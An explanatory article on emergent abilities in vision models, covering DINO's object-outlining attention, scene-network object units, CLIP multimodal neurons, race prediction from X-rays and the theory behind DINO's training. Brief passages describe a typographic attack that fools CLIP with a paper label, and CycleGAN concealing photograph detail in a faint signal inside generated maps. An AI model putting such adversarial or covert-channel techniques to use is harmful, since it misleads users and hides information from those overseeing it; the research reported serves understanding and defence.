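# Emergent behaviour in computer vision models, and what it means for a trained network to figure something out

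## What does a vision model learn, and when is an ability called emergent?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video, such as which objects are present, where they are and how they move. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. Developers usually train a network on one narrow task, but researchers who examine trained networks have repeatedly found abilities that were not part of that task, which they often call emergent.

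A well-known case is DINO, a network trained without labels on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), by Caron, Touvron and colleagues, mapped which parts of a picture the network drew on most heavily, and the highlighted area covered the main object and followed its edges. In *ViTAMINS* (2026), a later study of related training methods, the sharpest maps of a picture of a dog pick out the animal's head and feet. Nobody had given these networks outlines to copy. Facebook AI's announcement of DINO, *Advancing the state of the art in computer vision with self-supervised Transformers* (2021), described outlining objects as one of the hardest problems in the field because it requires that AI "truly understand what is in an image". Maps like these are limited evidence for such a large claim, and judging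 it requires some knowledge of what the network computes and what its training rewarded.

### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Its input is an image, stored as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. It then applies a simple function to the sums, such as setting negative ones to zero, and passes the results on. The last layer produces the output, which might be one score for each of a thousand categories. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless.

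Training adjusts the weights. It needs a training objective, a formula that turns the network's output into a single number which training makes as small (or as large) as it can. Where smaller is better, the number is called the error or loss. The computer runs a batch of images through the network, calculates the loss L, and works out for every weight w how L would change if w rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

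w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this with new batches until the loss stops falling or the budget runs out. Nobody decides what each weight should do, and nobody could, because there are tens or hundreds of millions of them. Each update is calculated only to lower the loss, whatever the network comes to compute as a result.

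Developers usually freeze a network's weights once training ends. Its activations, the numbers it computes for a given input, still vary from one image to the next, and researchers can record all of them. Caron and colleagues froze DINO, stored its final activations for ImageNet's training images, and classified each new image by a vote among the stored images with the most similar activations. The best small version classified 78.3% of the new images correctly across a thousand categories. DINO had been trained without labels, which were used only for the vote. The result therefore shows that pictures of the same kind of thing lie close together in DINO's activations, but not that the network has anything like a name for them.

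### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

For most of the 2010s the standard vision model was the convolutional network. Its layers consist of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond to a local pattern such as an edge. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's responses, so a deep network can progress from edges to textures and shapes. Because a single filter covers only neighbouring pixels, the network needs many layers to relate distant parts of an image, as Bourceanu, De La Fuente and colleagues point out in *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025). The design therefore builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern is the same wherever it appears.

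The vision transformer drops most of this. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) took the transformer, which was developed for text, and gave it pieces of images instead of words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, gives 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in the base model) and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. It also includes one extra vector that belongs to no patch, called the classification token or summary token, which collects information from the whole image. In a network trained on labels, the final layer predicts the category from this token. DINO also has this token, but is trained without labels.

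The 197 vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 12 in the base model, in which they exchange information through attention. From every vector the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each by multiplication with trained weights. The share that vector i takes from vector j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the keys and the sum runs over all the vectors. The shares add up to one, and the update for vector i is the average of all the values, weighted by those shares. A patch in one corner can thus draw on a patch in the opposite corner in the very first block. Several attention heads, each with weights of its own, do this side by side.

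The map that shows the dog is the summary token's row in this table of shares, with each number aᵢⱼ placed over its patch of the photograph. "Attention" here is a technical term for a weighted average and does not imply interest, focus or noticing.

Vision transformers need more training data than convolutional networks because, apart from cutting images into patches, very little in their design reflects the fact that images are two-dimensional. At the start of training, the position vectors contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn this from the images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers trained on ImageNet alone, without strong measures against overfitting, scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or outperformed the convolutional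 networks. Much of what a vision transformer captures about space is therefore learned, which is one reason its unplanned spatial abilities attracted so much interest.

### What the main training objectives reward

The most familiar objective is labelled classification. People assign each training image to a category, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct category. The loss is about 0.1 when the network is confidently right (p = 0.9) and about 4.6 when it is confidently wrong (p = 0.01). Anything that helps the network separate the categories lowers the loss. The formula does not include the object's location. Caron and colleagues complain that such labels often reduce the rich content of a picture to a single concept from a fixed list.

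Self-supervised training uses targets made from the data instead of human labels. DINO does this through self-distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to match the output of another, the teacher. The teacher isn't trained beforehand, and its weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. DINO takes several crops from a single photograph, some covering more than half of it and others only a small part, then varies the colours and blurs some of the crops. The student receives all the crops and the teacher only the large ones, and the loss measures how far their outputs differ when they process different crops. This trains the student to produce similar outputs for different versions of one picture. Meta AI (2022) gave the example of a rabbit in shadow, which should count as similar to a rabbit in bright sunlight. The two networks would also agree perfectly if they gave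 the same output for every image. DINO prevents this by adjusting the teacher's output so that it can neither settle on one dominant value nor spread evenly over all of them.

Another self-supervised objective is to fill in missing patches. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid a random 75% of each image's patches, leaving 49 of 196 visible, and trained a network to predict the missing pixels. The loss is the average squared difference between predicted and real pixels, counted only on the hidden patches. The high proportion matters because neighbouring parts of an image are so similar that a network could fill small gaps by extending the surrounding lines and textures. That no longer works well when three quarters of the image is missing.

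Captions give a model more information to learn from than category labels do. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained a model called CLIP to match each image with its text. One part of CLIP turns images into vectors and another does the same for texts. Training pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes those of false pairs apart. Each batch contains 32,768 true pairs among over a billion possible pairings. After training, a user can write out some category names, and CLIP picks the closest one for a new image. This is zero-shot use, which relies on a prompt alone, without any training examples for the task. On ImageNet, CLIP matched a well-known convolutional network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples, without using any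 of those examples itself.

Diffusion models learn to generate pictures by removing noise. During training, the computer adds a known amount of random noise to an image, and the loss measures how well the network estimates what was added. To make a new picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Many current systems do this on a compressed version of the image, which saves computation.

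For video, the training objective can involve time as well as space. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model trained on over a million hours of video, with parts of each clip masked out. The model predicts the activations that a slowly updated copy of its encoder produces for the missing parts, so it does not have to reproduce the exact pixels of every leaf or ripple. Video generators usually learn to denoise whole clips instead.

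None of these formulas contains a term for object outlines, depth or the laws of motion, but learning such things can still help lower the loss. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP had learned to read printed text and to guess where a photograph was taken. Neither ability is surprising, because captions on the internet often quote a sign or name a city, so the objective very probably rewarded both. "Nobody trained it for this" is accurate only in the narrow sense that nobody wrote the ability down as a target.

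### Two meanings of "emergent"

Researchers use the word "emergent" in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reviewed the literature on language models and found that some researchers use it for capacities a model was not explicitly trained to have, while others mean a sudden jump in performance as models or their training data grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines the sudden kind: performance stays near chance until the model reaches a critical size, then climbs well above it, and nobody could have predicted the climb by extrapolating from smaller models. Academic authors use this definition most, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the competing definitions. Krakauer and colleagues give three-digit addition as an example of such a jump: a model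 with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

An ability can have one of these properties without the other. Nobody trained CLIP specifically to read signs, yet its overall performance on new tasks improved smoothly and predictably across eight models that spanned almost a hundredfold range of computing power. An unplanned ability also need not improve with size. DINO's successors are far larger than the original, and Meta AI's *Introducing DINOv3* lists 80 million parameters for DINO and a billion for DINOv2. But in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) found both DINOv2 and DINOv3 far worse than DINO at finding objects unaided, and attributed this to a change in the training objective. The ability is not exclusive to label-free training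 either. In *Spec²R*, Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026) recovered object-shaped attention in label-trained transformers with brief additional training.

From here on, "emergent" describes an ability that the training objective did not specify. Claiming that such an ability appeared suddenly requires separate evidence.

Some researchers would accept neither usage. Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the term for cases where good performance comes with a new, simpler internal description of the problem, much as fluid dynamics describes water without following each molecule. They consider "learning" an adequate word for most of the rest. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), a study of transformers trained on an artificial language, presents a related view, in which a structure emerges inside the model and an observer sees only the resulting change in ability. A clear advantage of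 this stricter usage is that it directs researchers to look inside the network, which matters because a correct output or an attractive map could come about in several ways.

### Worked out, or only apparently so?

When researchers find an emergent ability, they can ask whether the network has worked something out or only appears to have. The same dispute exists about language models. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* contrasts the linguist Emily Bender's description of such a model as a "stochastic parrot", which repeats patterns from its training text, with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's view that it certainly builds some representation of the world. For DINO, the question is whether something inside the network represents the dog as an object separate from the grass behind it, or whether a less interesting explanation would account for the same map.

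One such explanation is that the network may have memorized its training examples, or something close to them, and may handle a new photograph by its resemblance to old ones. Kaiming He and colleagues remark that models can now "easily overfit one million images", meaning they can fit the training set so closely that they perform poorly on other images.

The network may also have learned a shortcut, a rule that works on data like the training data but fails when an accidental correlation no longer holds. For example, if the dogs in a collection are usually centred and in sharp focus, a rule that selects whatever is central and sharp will outline most of them.

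Or the analyst may be reading more into the network than is there. An attention map has no outlines, so the analyst has to choose where to draw them. To compare DINO with a label-trained network, Caron and colleagues showed the best attention head of each, keeping only the patches that together held 60% of its attention.

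## What have image models learned that nobody asked them to learn?

The analyst's choices matter as much for a single unit as for an attention map. A unit is one filter of a convolutional network. Researchers can collect the pictures that activate it most and look for what they have in common. In 2014, researchers used this procedure to find an early, well-documented case of an emergent ability in computer vision.

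### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied a network trained to classify 2.4 million photographs into 205 scene categories, such as bedroom or art gallery. The labels did not name the objects in the scenes.

For each unit, the researchers selected the images that activated it most strongly from a pool of 200,000. To find which part of an image activated the unit, they covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, ran the network again and recorded the change in activation, repeating this at about 5,000 positions per image. They used the results to estimate the typical size and shape of the region the unit responds to, then cut out the relevant parts of its top 60 images. Paid online workers described the theme the cut-outs shared, marked any that did not fit, and classified the theme as a colour, a texture,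 a surface, part of an object, a whole object or a scene. The unit's precision is the share of cut-outs that fitted the theme.

Units in the early layers responded more to colours and simple lines, and those in later layers more to objects and scenes. In the last convolutional stage, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, so the other 141 apparently did. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people, and six to lamps, each to a different type. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet had fewer object units, even though ImageNet's labels name objects.

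The number of units that detected each object correlated strongly (0.84) with how often that object was the best clue for telling one scene from another, but only moderately (0.54) with how often it appeared in scene photographs. Zhou and colleagues also deleted objects from correctly classified photographs, always removing the one that lowered the score least, until the network got the scene wrong. In 87% of bedrooms the bed was among the last things left, compared with 28% for the wall. The network therefore seems to use the kinds of objects that people find when they inspect its units.

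The units may not deserve the name "detectors". A smoke alarm that sounds only for real fires has perfect precision, even if it stays silent in 95% of them. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) looked for this kind of failure in AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet. They recorded how about 5,200 units responded to all 721,536 training images that the network classified correctly, rather than only the 60 that activated each unit most.

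One unit was a poor detector of monarch butterflies, even though 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed them. Those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the activation threshold for counting an image as a monarch finds more of the butterflies but also lets in more images of other things. At the threshold that best balanced finding monarchs against excluding other images, over 99% of the images above it showed something other than a monarch.

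The 99% figure sounds worse than it is, because fewer than two in every thousand images were monarchs. If a unit responded to every monarch and to 2% of the other images, about 92% of its responses would be to images that weren't monarchs. The low hit rate at the strict threshold is a stronger objection.

AlexNet was trained on object labels, so the butterfly unit does not directly test the 2014 claim. Gale and colleagues also examined units in scene-trained networks that a later automatic method had classed as bus detectors. On average, the most selective of these responded about ten times as strongly to buses as to other images, but only 53 of the 100 images that activated it most were buses. This test was somewhat harsh because it used ImageNet photographs instead of scenes and relied on each photograph's official label, whereas Zhou's workers had judged the highlighted region.

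The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that training on scene names alone produces units that respond much more to some objects than to others, and that these units favour the objects most useful for naming scenes. Gale and colleagues accept that the butterfly unit responds to features more common in monarchs than elsewhere. They also cite a later experiment in which removing the most selective units harmed recognition of the matching categories more than recognition of others. But the word "detector" is misleading, because no single unit reliably indicates whether its object is present.

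### A CLIP unit for a photograph, a drawing and a word

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., OpenAI, 2021) describes units that respond to one subject however it is depicted. The researchers found them in a convolutional version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. One unit responded to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of the character, and an image of the printed word "spider". The researchers compared such units to cells in the human brain that respond to photographs, drawings and the written name of one famous person.

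For a unit that responded to Donald Trump, they labelled about 650 images by hand, drawn from different levels of activation rather than only the strongest. Pictures of Trump produced the strongest activations, and associated politicians and political imagery produced weaker ones. This shows what kind of image usually produces a given level of activation, but not what share of all pictures of Trump would reach it, which is the figure Gale and colleagues would want.

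CLIP's objective makes such units useful. A caption that mentions Spider-Man may accompany a film still, a drawing or a cover with the name printed on it, and CLIP is trained to place all three images near the same text. A unit that responds similarly to all three makes this easier.

The same property can make CLIP misidentify objects. Shown a Granny Smith apple, CLIP gave the correct label a probability of 85.6%. When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7%. They called this a typographic attack, and it requires no technical skill beyond handwriting. Words in internet pictures usually name something relevant, so training had done little to make the model distinguish a written name from the thing itself.

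Later work suggests that CLIP's ability to read text in an image is partly separable from its ability to recognise what the image shows. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (Hufe et al., 2025) traces the errors that written text causes in transformer versions of the model to particular attention heads in the later layers, which pass information about the text to the summary token. Switching these heads off made the models harder to mislead and reduced their accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%.

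### Self-reported race in X-rays

People can easily recognise a bed or a written word once they know that a unit responds to it. Medical scans are a stranger case, because nobody could identify what the networks were using. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict from scans whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The researchers treated race as a social category, not a biological one, and noted that radiologists generally believe it cannot be seen in a scan.

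The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient from the group in question than to one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On chest X-rays from three collections, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99. It stayed between 0.91 and 0.98 when the researchers tested a network on a collection it had not been trained on. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 per patient on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

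Gichoya and colleagues then looked for other explanations for the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a patient's recorded diagnoses reached 0.61 at best. A combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Bone density differs on average between groups, so the researchers clipped the brightest pixels, which show bone, but the AUC for Black patients was still 0.96. When they trained a model on data balanced for disease, however, the AUC fell to 0.75, so disease may play a larger part than the recorded diagnoses suggest.

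Degrading the images reduced performance surprisingly little. Blacking out any one-ninth of the picture hardly affected it, and in most cases one-ninth alone was almost enough. Networks trained on images filtered to leave only fine texture still did well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Blurring the test images did more damage, reducing the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72. Predictions were better than chance even with images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. The signal, whatever it is, is spread across the image and across coarse and fine detail.

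These networks were trained on race labels, so the surprise was that the images contained the information, not that the networks learned a task nobody had set. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, includes an experiment closer to emergence. The team trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and trained only a new final layer to predict race from its activations. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients. The team concluded that networks were likely to pick up cues to race and use them in their decisions.

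More recent work casts doubt on both parts of that conclusion. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, ran a similar test on X-rays from the same source and obtained an AUC of only 0.64, or 0.62 on a second hospital's images. The results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they used only frontal views and one image per patient, and randomly rotated and flipped the images during training. Cropping the images to the lungs reduced the 0.62 to 0.59 with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. They also summarise work by Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much information about race in a disease network as in one trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. This suggests that disease training adds little, and that general visual features carry some information about race whatever the network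 learned them for.

Researchers also know more now about where the information comes from. Banerjee and colleagues had considered scanner settings and technicians' habits but thought them an insufficient explanation, partly because the networks worked across hospitals. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), by Lotter, gave such factors a larger role. According to Sutariya and Petersen, technical settings such as the view position were major contributors. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues discarded the anatomy and kept only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, and some ability to predict race remained. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes a system for putting differences between sets of scans into words, attributes the predictions largely to non-biological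 factors. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reached a similar conclusion about heart ultrasound, where the predictions did not carry over well between institutions.

Many small differences in how hospitals take pictures, and in who gets which kind of picture, could add up to a strong signal of race even if there is no hidden anatomical sign of it. Nobody has yet fully explained the 2022 figures.

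The practical worry is that diagnoses might depend on race without doctors noticing. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models and found no significant racial gap in diagnostic AUC within either of two hospitals. But when the models used one decision threshold for everyone, false-alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. These gaps matter to patients, but they do not prove that a model uses race, because the groups may also differ in age or illness.

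### The photograph concealed in a map

CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of picture without matched examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Two further networks learn to tell generated pictures from real ones, which pushes F and G towards realistic output. To keep the map faithful to the photograph, the objective also includes a cycle loss:

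‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The first term measures how much a photograph changes after F turns it into a map and G turns it back, and the second does the same for maps. The designers hoped the map would preserve the meaning of the scene, with roads where the photograph has roads.

The reconstructed photographs contained details that the generated maps seemed to lack. One original photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, yet G reproduced the dots exactly from that map. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's local contrast, they found fine variation in areas that had looked blank.

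To study this signal, they added random noise to the maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, which is invisible to the eye, did almost as much damage as any larger amount. Saving the maps as JPEGs, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstructions. Smoother noise, spread over neighbouring pixels, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint, fine-grained pattern rather than in the visible roads and buildings.

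The researchers pasted a tree into a photograph at two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. But adding the same change to a completely different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the pattern is not a simple code with a fixed symbol for "tree".

Calling this "hiding" is natural, but it doesn't imply an intention to deceive. Many photographs correspond to the same map, since a map leaves out the colour of a roof and the position of each tree. The cycle loss nevertheless required F and G to recover those details, while the realism requirement penalised any visible trace of them in the map. A faint signal in the map satisfied both requirements. Because the networks were trained together, G became more sensitive to tiny changes as F learned to produce them. Chu and colleagues showed that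 this also made G easy to manipulate, since a small, carefully calculated change to almost any map could make it output a photograph of their choosing.

Other researchers soon used this reversibility. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a review of methods for hiding messages in pictures, describes one built on CycleGAN. Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map an extra channel for the missing details, so the networks would no longer need to store them in the visible image.

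### How far the cases are alike

In three of the four cases, the unplanned ability clearly served the training objective. Recognising a bed helps to name a bedroom, and responding similarly to a character and its printed name helps to match images with captions. CycleGAN's objective practically required the concealed signal, because a map without it could not hold enough detail to rebuild the photograph. The designers had not foreseen every way a network could meet the objectives they set.

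The finding about race in X-rays fits this pattern less well. The networks that reached an AUC near 0.98 were trained to predict race. The networks trained to detect disease also carried information about race, but it may not have helped them detect disease.

The cases also differ in how well they show that a network uses the information researchers found in it. Adding noise to CycleGAN's maps ruined the photographs it rebuilt from them, and putting a paper label on an object changed CLIP's answer. For race in the disease networks, the main evidence is that a newly trained classifier can extract it, which doesn't show whether race affects any of the diagnoses.

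## Why does a model trained without labels learn to outline objects?

DINO is trained only to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same photograph. To explain why its attention outlines objects, we therefore have to show why using information from the object's patches would lower the training loss.

### The DINO algorithm

Caron and colleagues give the student (weights θₛ) and the teacher (weights θₜ) the same design. A training step runs as follows.

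1. The computer cuts a set V of crops from one photograph. Two are large (x₁ and x₂, resized to 224 by 224 pixels) and several are small (96 by 96).
2. Each network produces K = 65,536 output numbers per crop, the student for all of V and the teacher only for x₁ and x₂. Nobody has assigned these numbers a meaning.
3. A softmax, the same formula that turns attention scores into shares, converts each list of outputs g(x) into shares that add up to one: Pₛ(x) = softmax(gₛ(x) / τₛ) for the student and Pₜ(x) = softmax((gₜ(x) − c) / τₜ) for the teacher. Here c is a running average of the teacher's outputs, and the temperatures τ control how far the largest output dominates.
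4. The computer adjusts the student's weights to lower the loss, then updates the teacher's moving average: θₜ ← λθₜ + (1 − λ)θₛ, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1 over the course of training.

The loss is a sum of cross-entropies, which measure how badly the student's shares match the teacher's:

L = Σ_{x ∈ {x₁, x₂}} Σ_{x′ ∈ V, x′ ≠ x} H(Pₜ(x), Pₛ(x′)), where H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ

With eight small crops, the sum has 18 terms. Two compare one large crop with the other, and the remaining 16 compare a small crop with a large one.

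Two adjustments to the teacher's output keep the networks from giving the same answer for every image. Subtracting c (centring) stops a single output from dominating, because an output that is high for every image loses its advantage, but it pushes the networks towards K equal outputs. A low teacher temperature (sharpening) does the opposite. When Caron and colleagues removed either adjustment, training collapsed into the constant answer that adjustment prevents. Training also failed when the teacher was a plain copy of the student, with nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet of 0.1%, which is chance for a thousand categories, compared with 72.8% when the teacher was a moving average of the student.

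### From an attention map to a score

Caron and colleagues formed a mask from the patches that hold 60% of the summary token's attention in the last block. They compared it with a hand-drawn outline of the object using the Jaccard score, which is the area that the mask and object share divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

DINO scored 45.9 on the validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard collection with hand-drawn outlines. A network of the same design trained with labels scored 27.3, and a network with random weights scored 22.0. The paper's appendix lists the same scores with a threshold of 80%, so the exact cut-off is uncertain. If a mask and an object have equal areas, a score of 45.9 means about 63% of the mask lies on the object, and 22.0 means about 36%. DINO's masks are clearly better than the others, but rough.

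Part of the score may come from how people take photographs. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) averaged DINO's attention maps over 5,000 ImageNet pictures and found blobs in the centre, which it attributes to photographers' habit of centring the subject. A plain disc in the middle of every picture might also beat a random network, and the 2021 comparison does not include one. However, Caron and colleagues show individual attention heads that pick out a small flag and partly hidden bushes, although these are selected examples.

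A video test is harder to pass by favouring the centre of the frame. The researchers took an object's outline in the first frame and carried it forward by matching each patch to the most similar patches in earlier frames, without further training. The small DINO with 8-pixel patches scored 69.9, and its label-trained counterpart scored 66.0. On the attention masks, they had scored 44.7 and 23.7. So the label-trained network's patches carry nearly as much information about where an object is as DINO's do, even though its final attention map barely shows it.

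### What two views of a photograph share

Suppose the photograph shows a dog on grass. Two overlapping crops differ in framing, scale and colour, but both will contain grass and probably much of the dog. Grass appears in thousands of other photographs, though, and centring and sharpening keep the networks from giving every photograph the same output. An output based on the dog is predictable from either crop and different from the outputs for most other photographs. The summary token can therefore lower the loss by taking most of its information from the dog's patches, and a map of where it gets its information will look like the dog.

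This account is plausible, but the 2021 experiments did not isolate it. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) came closer by retraining a larger vision transformer on ImageNet under more than 20 settings. Their main measure was part matching. Given a marked point on one object, such as an animal's ear, they found the patch with the most similar activations in a photograph of another object of the same kind. They counted a match as correct if its distance from the corresponding point was at most a tenth of the image's longer side. They also measured how well nearest neighbours predicted an image's category, but they did not score attention masks.

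| Crops used in training (DINO loss only) | Category accuracy (%) | Part matching (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two large | 72.4 | 31.2 |
| Two large, eight small | 79.1 | 32.0 |
| Four large | 74.6 | 32.9 |
| One large, eight small | 47.0 | 10.6 |
| One large crop in four colour versions | 22.4 | 20.1 |
| Large crops from two photographs of the same category | 31.0 | 7.3 |

The small crops contribute 16 of the 18 terms in the loss and raise category accuracy by almost seven points, but they add less than one point to part matching. Two additional large crops do slightly better with a similar amount of computation (392 more patches for the student to process, against 288 for the eight small crops). Caron and colleagues found a similar result for attention masks in their appendix, where DINO scored 45.1 without small crops and 45.9 with them. Most of the model's ability to match parts and outline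 objects seems to come from agreement between two large views.

The lower rows of the table show what that agreement depends on. Changing only the colours gives the network nothing to learn about shifted positions, and part matching falls by about a third. Pairing two different photographs from one category lowers it far more. It is not enough for both pictures to contain a dog, because photographs of different dogs have no particular ear or paw in common.

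Results on crop size support the same explanation. When Sunagad and colleagues fixed both crops at 16% of the picture, part matching was 17.6%. It rose to a peak of 31.2% with crops of 60%, then fell to 28.8% at 84%. Two crops of 60% must share at least a fifth of the picture, while two of 16% may not overlap at all. At 84%, the crops are so alike that the network learns little from matching them. The best crop size for naming the picture's category was smaller, at 40%.

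These results support the idea that DINO extracts whatever stays the same when the frame moves. They are weaker evidence that what stays the same is the object, because the marked points all lie on objects and ImageNet's photographs usually have one main subject. Training on pictures with no main subject would test this more directly. Sunagad and colleagues caution that the balance between components may change with more data and longer training.

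The title of Sunagad and colleagues' paper fits the original DINO loss better than that of its successor, DINOv2. DINOv2 adds a second loss, taken from a method called iBOT, that hides some image patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's activations for them. With this patch loss, adding the small crops raised part matching from 36.8% to 42.5%, and using four large crops raised it to 40.7%. The patch loss alone produced only 6.8%, so Sunagad and colleagues concluded that it refines structure created by comparing whole views.

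### Other objectives and a different architecture

Three other self-supervised methods also learn to outline objects. Their mask scores in the 2021 appendix are 46.3, 46.8 and 47.8, all slightly higher than DINO's. Like DINO, each trains a network to relate two views of one photograph, so their success fits the explanation above.

In *ViTAMINS Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers with Synthetic Hard Negatives*, Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues (2026) rediscovered that contrastive training can also produce object outlines, which they say researchers had considered exclusive to self-distillation. Contrastive training pulls two views of one image together and pushes other images away. They added artificial "other images" made to be hard to tell apart from the right answer. Their attention maps look sharp, but they don't report a mask score for them. On the video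 test, their network reached 44.3 and their own shortened version of DINO reached 39.1, while the published DINO, with longer training and small crops, had reached 61.8. These results are little help in judging which method produces the best outlines.

The multi-view explanation is harder to apply to networks that fill in missing patches. Walmer and colleagues compared six vision transformers, including the masked autoencoder (MAE) and a related model, BEiT. They applied the 60% rule at every layer and scored the best head. MAE and BEiT both produced masks comparable with DINO's, although neither learns by matching two crops and MAE's summary token has no loss of its own. Comparing views can therefore produce object-shaped attention but isn't necessary for it. Filling in patches probably also produces it because a network can fill in a missing patch of fur more accurately if it relies on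 the visible patches of the same animal.

This also limits what we can conclude from the iBOT loss failing when used alone. MAE predicts real pixels, which are a fixed target. iBOT's target is the activations of a teacher that starts out random and changes with the student, so the student may have nothing meaningful to match until another loss has given those activations some structure.

Walmer and colleagues also found that the masks stopped improving between the third and sixth of 12 layers in all six networks, including CLIP and one trained on category labels. In those two, the masks then got worse around the middle layers, as attention turned into sparse, repeating patterns with no obvious relation to the picture. The researchers suggest that by these later layers the network has finished analysing the layout of the scene and is working towards its final answer. A network trained with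 labels can apparently still separate an object from its background, but the separation no longer shows in the last layer, the only one Caron and colleagues examined.

The design of the network can also keep that sign visible. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, trained an architecture called CRATE on ordinary category labels. They derived its layers from an explicit goal for the set of patch vectors Z, which is to make the following quantity large:

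R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

R(Z) is roughly the number of bits needed to store the vectors together, and Rᶜ is the number needed when each is described using a few simple families of vectors, U. The last term counts the non-zero numbers in the vectors. A high value of the whole expression means the vectors differ from one another overall but fall into compact groups, and each vector has few non-zero numbers. Every layer takes one step towards compact groups and another towards fewer non-zero numbers.

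The first of these steps is almost the same as ordinary attention, differing mainly in that each head uses one matrix for the query, key and value, where a standard transformer uses three. Each patch therefore draws most on the patches that resemble it after that matrix is applied, which favours grouping by similarity. Yu, Chu and colleagues report object-shaped maps like DINO's and consider the shared matrix crucial. They call CRATE the first label-trained vision model with emergent segmentation, but this is true of late layers at most, given what Walmer and colleagues found in the middle layers of a standard network. Wróbel and colleagues recovered object-shaped attention with brief extra training, which also suggests that the information was already present.

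### Patches that reflect their position

A region in a map can look meaningful for a reason unrelated to objects. Sky is usually at the top of a photograph and ground at the bottom, so a network that labelled patches by position alone would often appear to have recognised them. Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, looked for this in eight self-supervised models. They sorted patch activations from many photographs into 27 clusters and measured how much a patch's position reveals about its cluster:

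I(P; C) / H(C)

The numerator is the information that position P and cluster C share, and the denominator is the total uncertainty about the cluster. The result is 0 if position gives no information about the cluster. Human labels also score above 0 because real scenes have a typical layout, so their score serves as the baseline.

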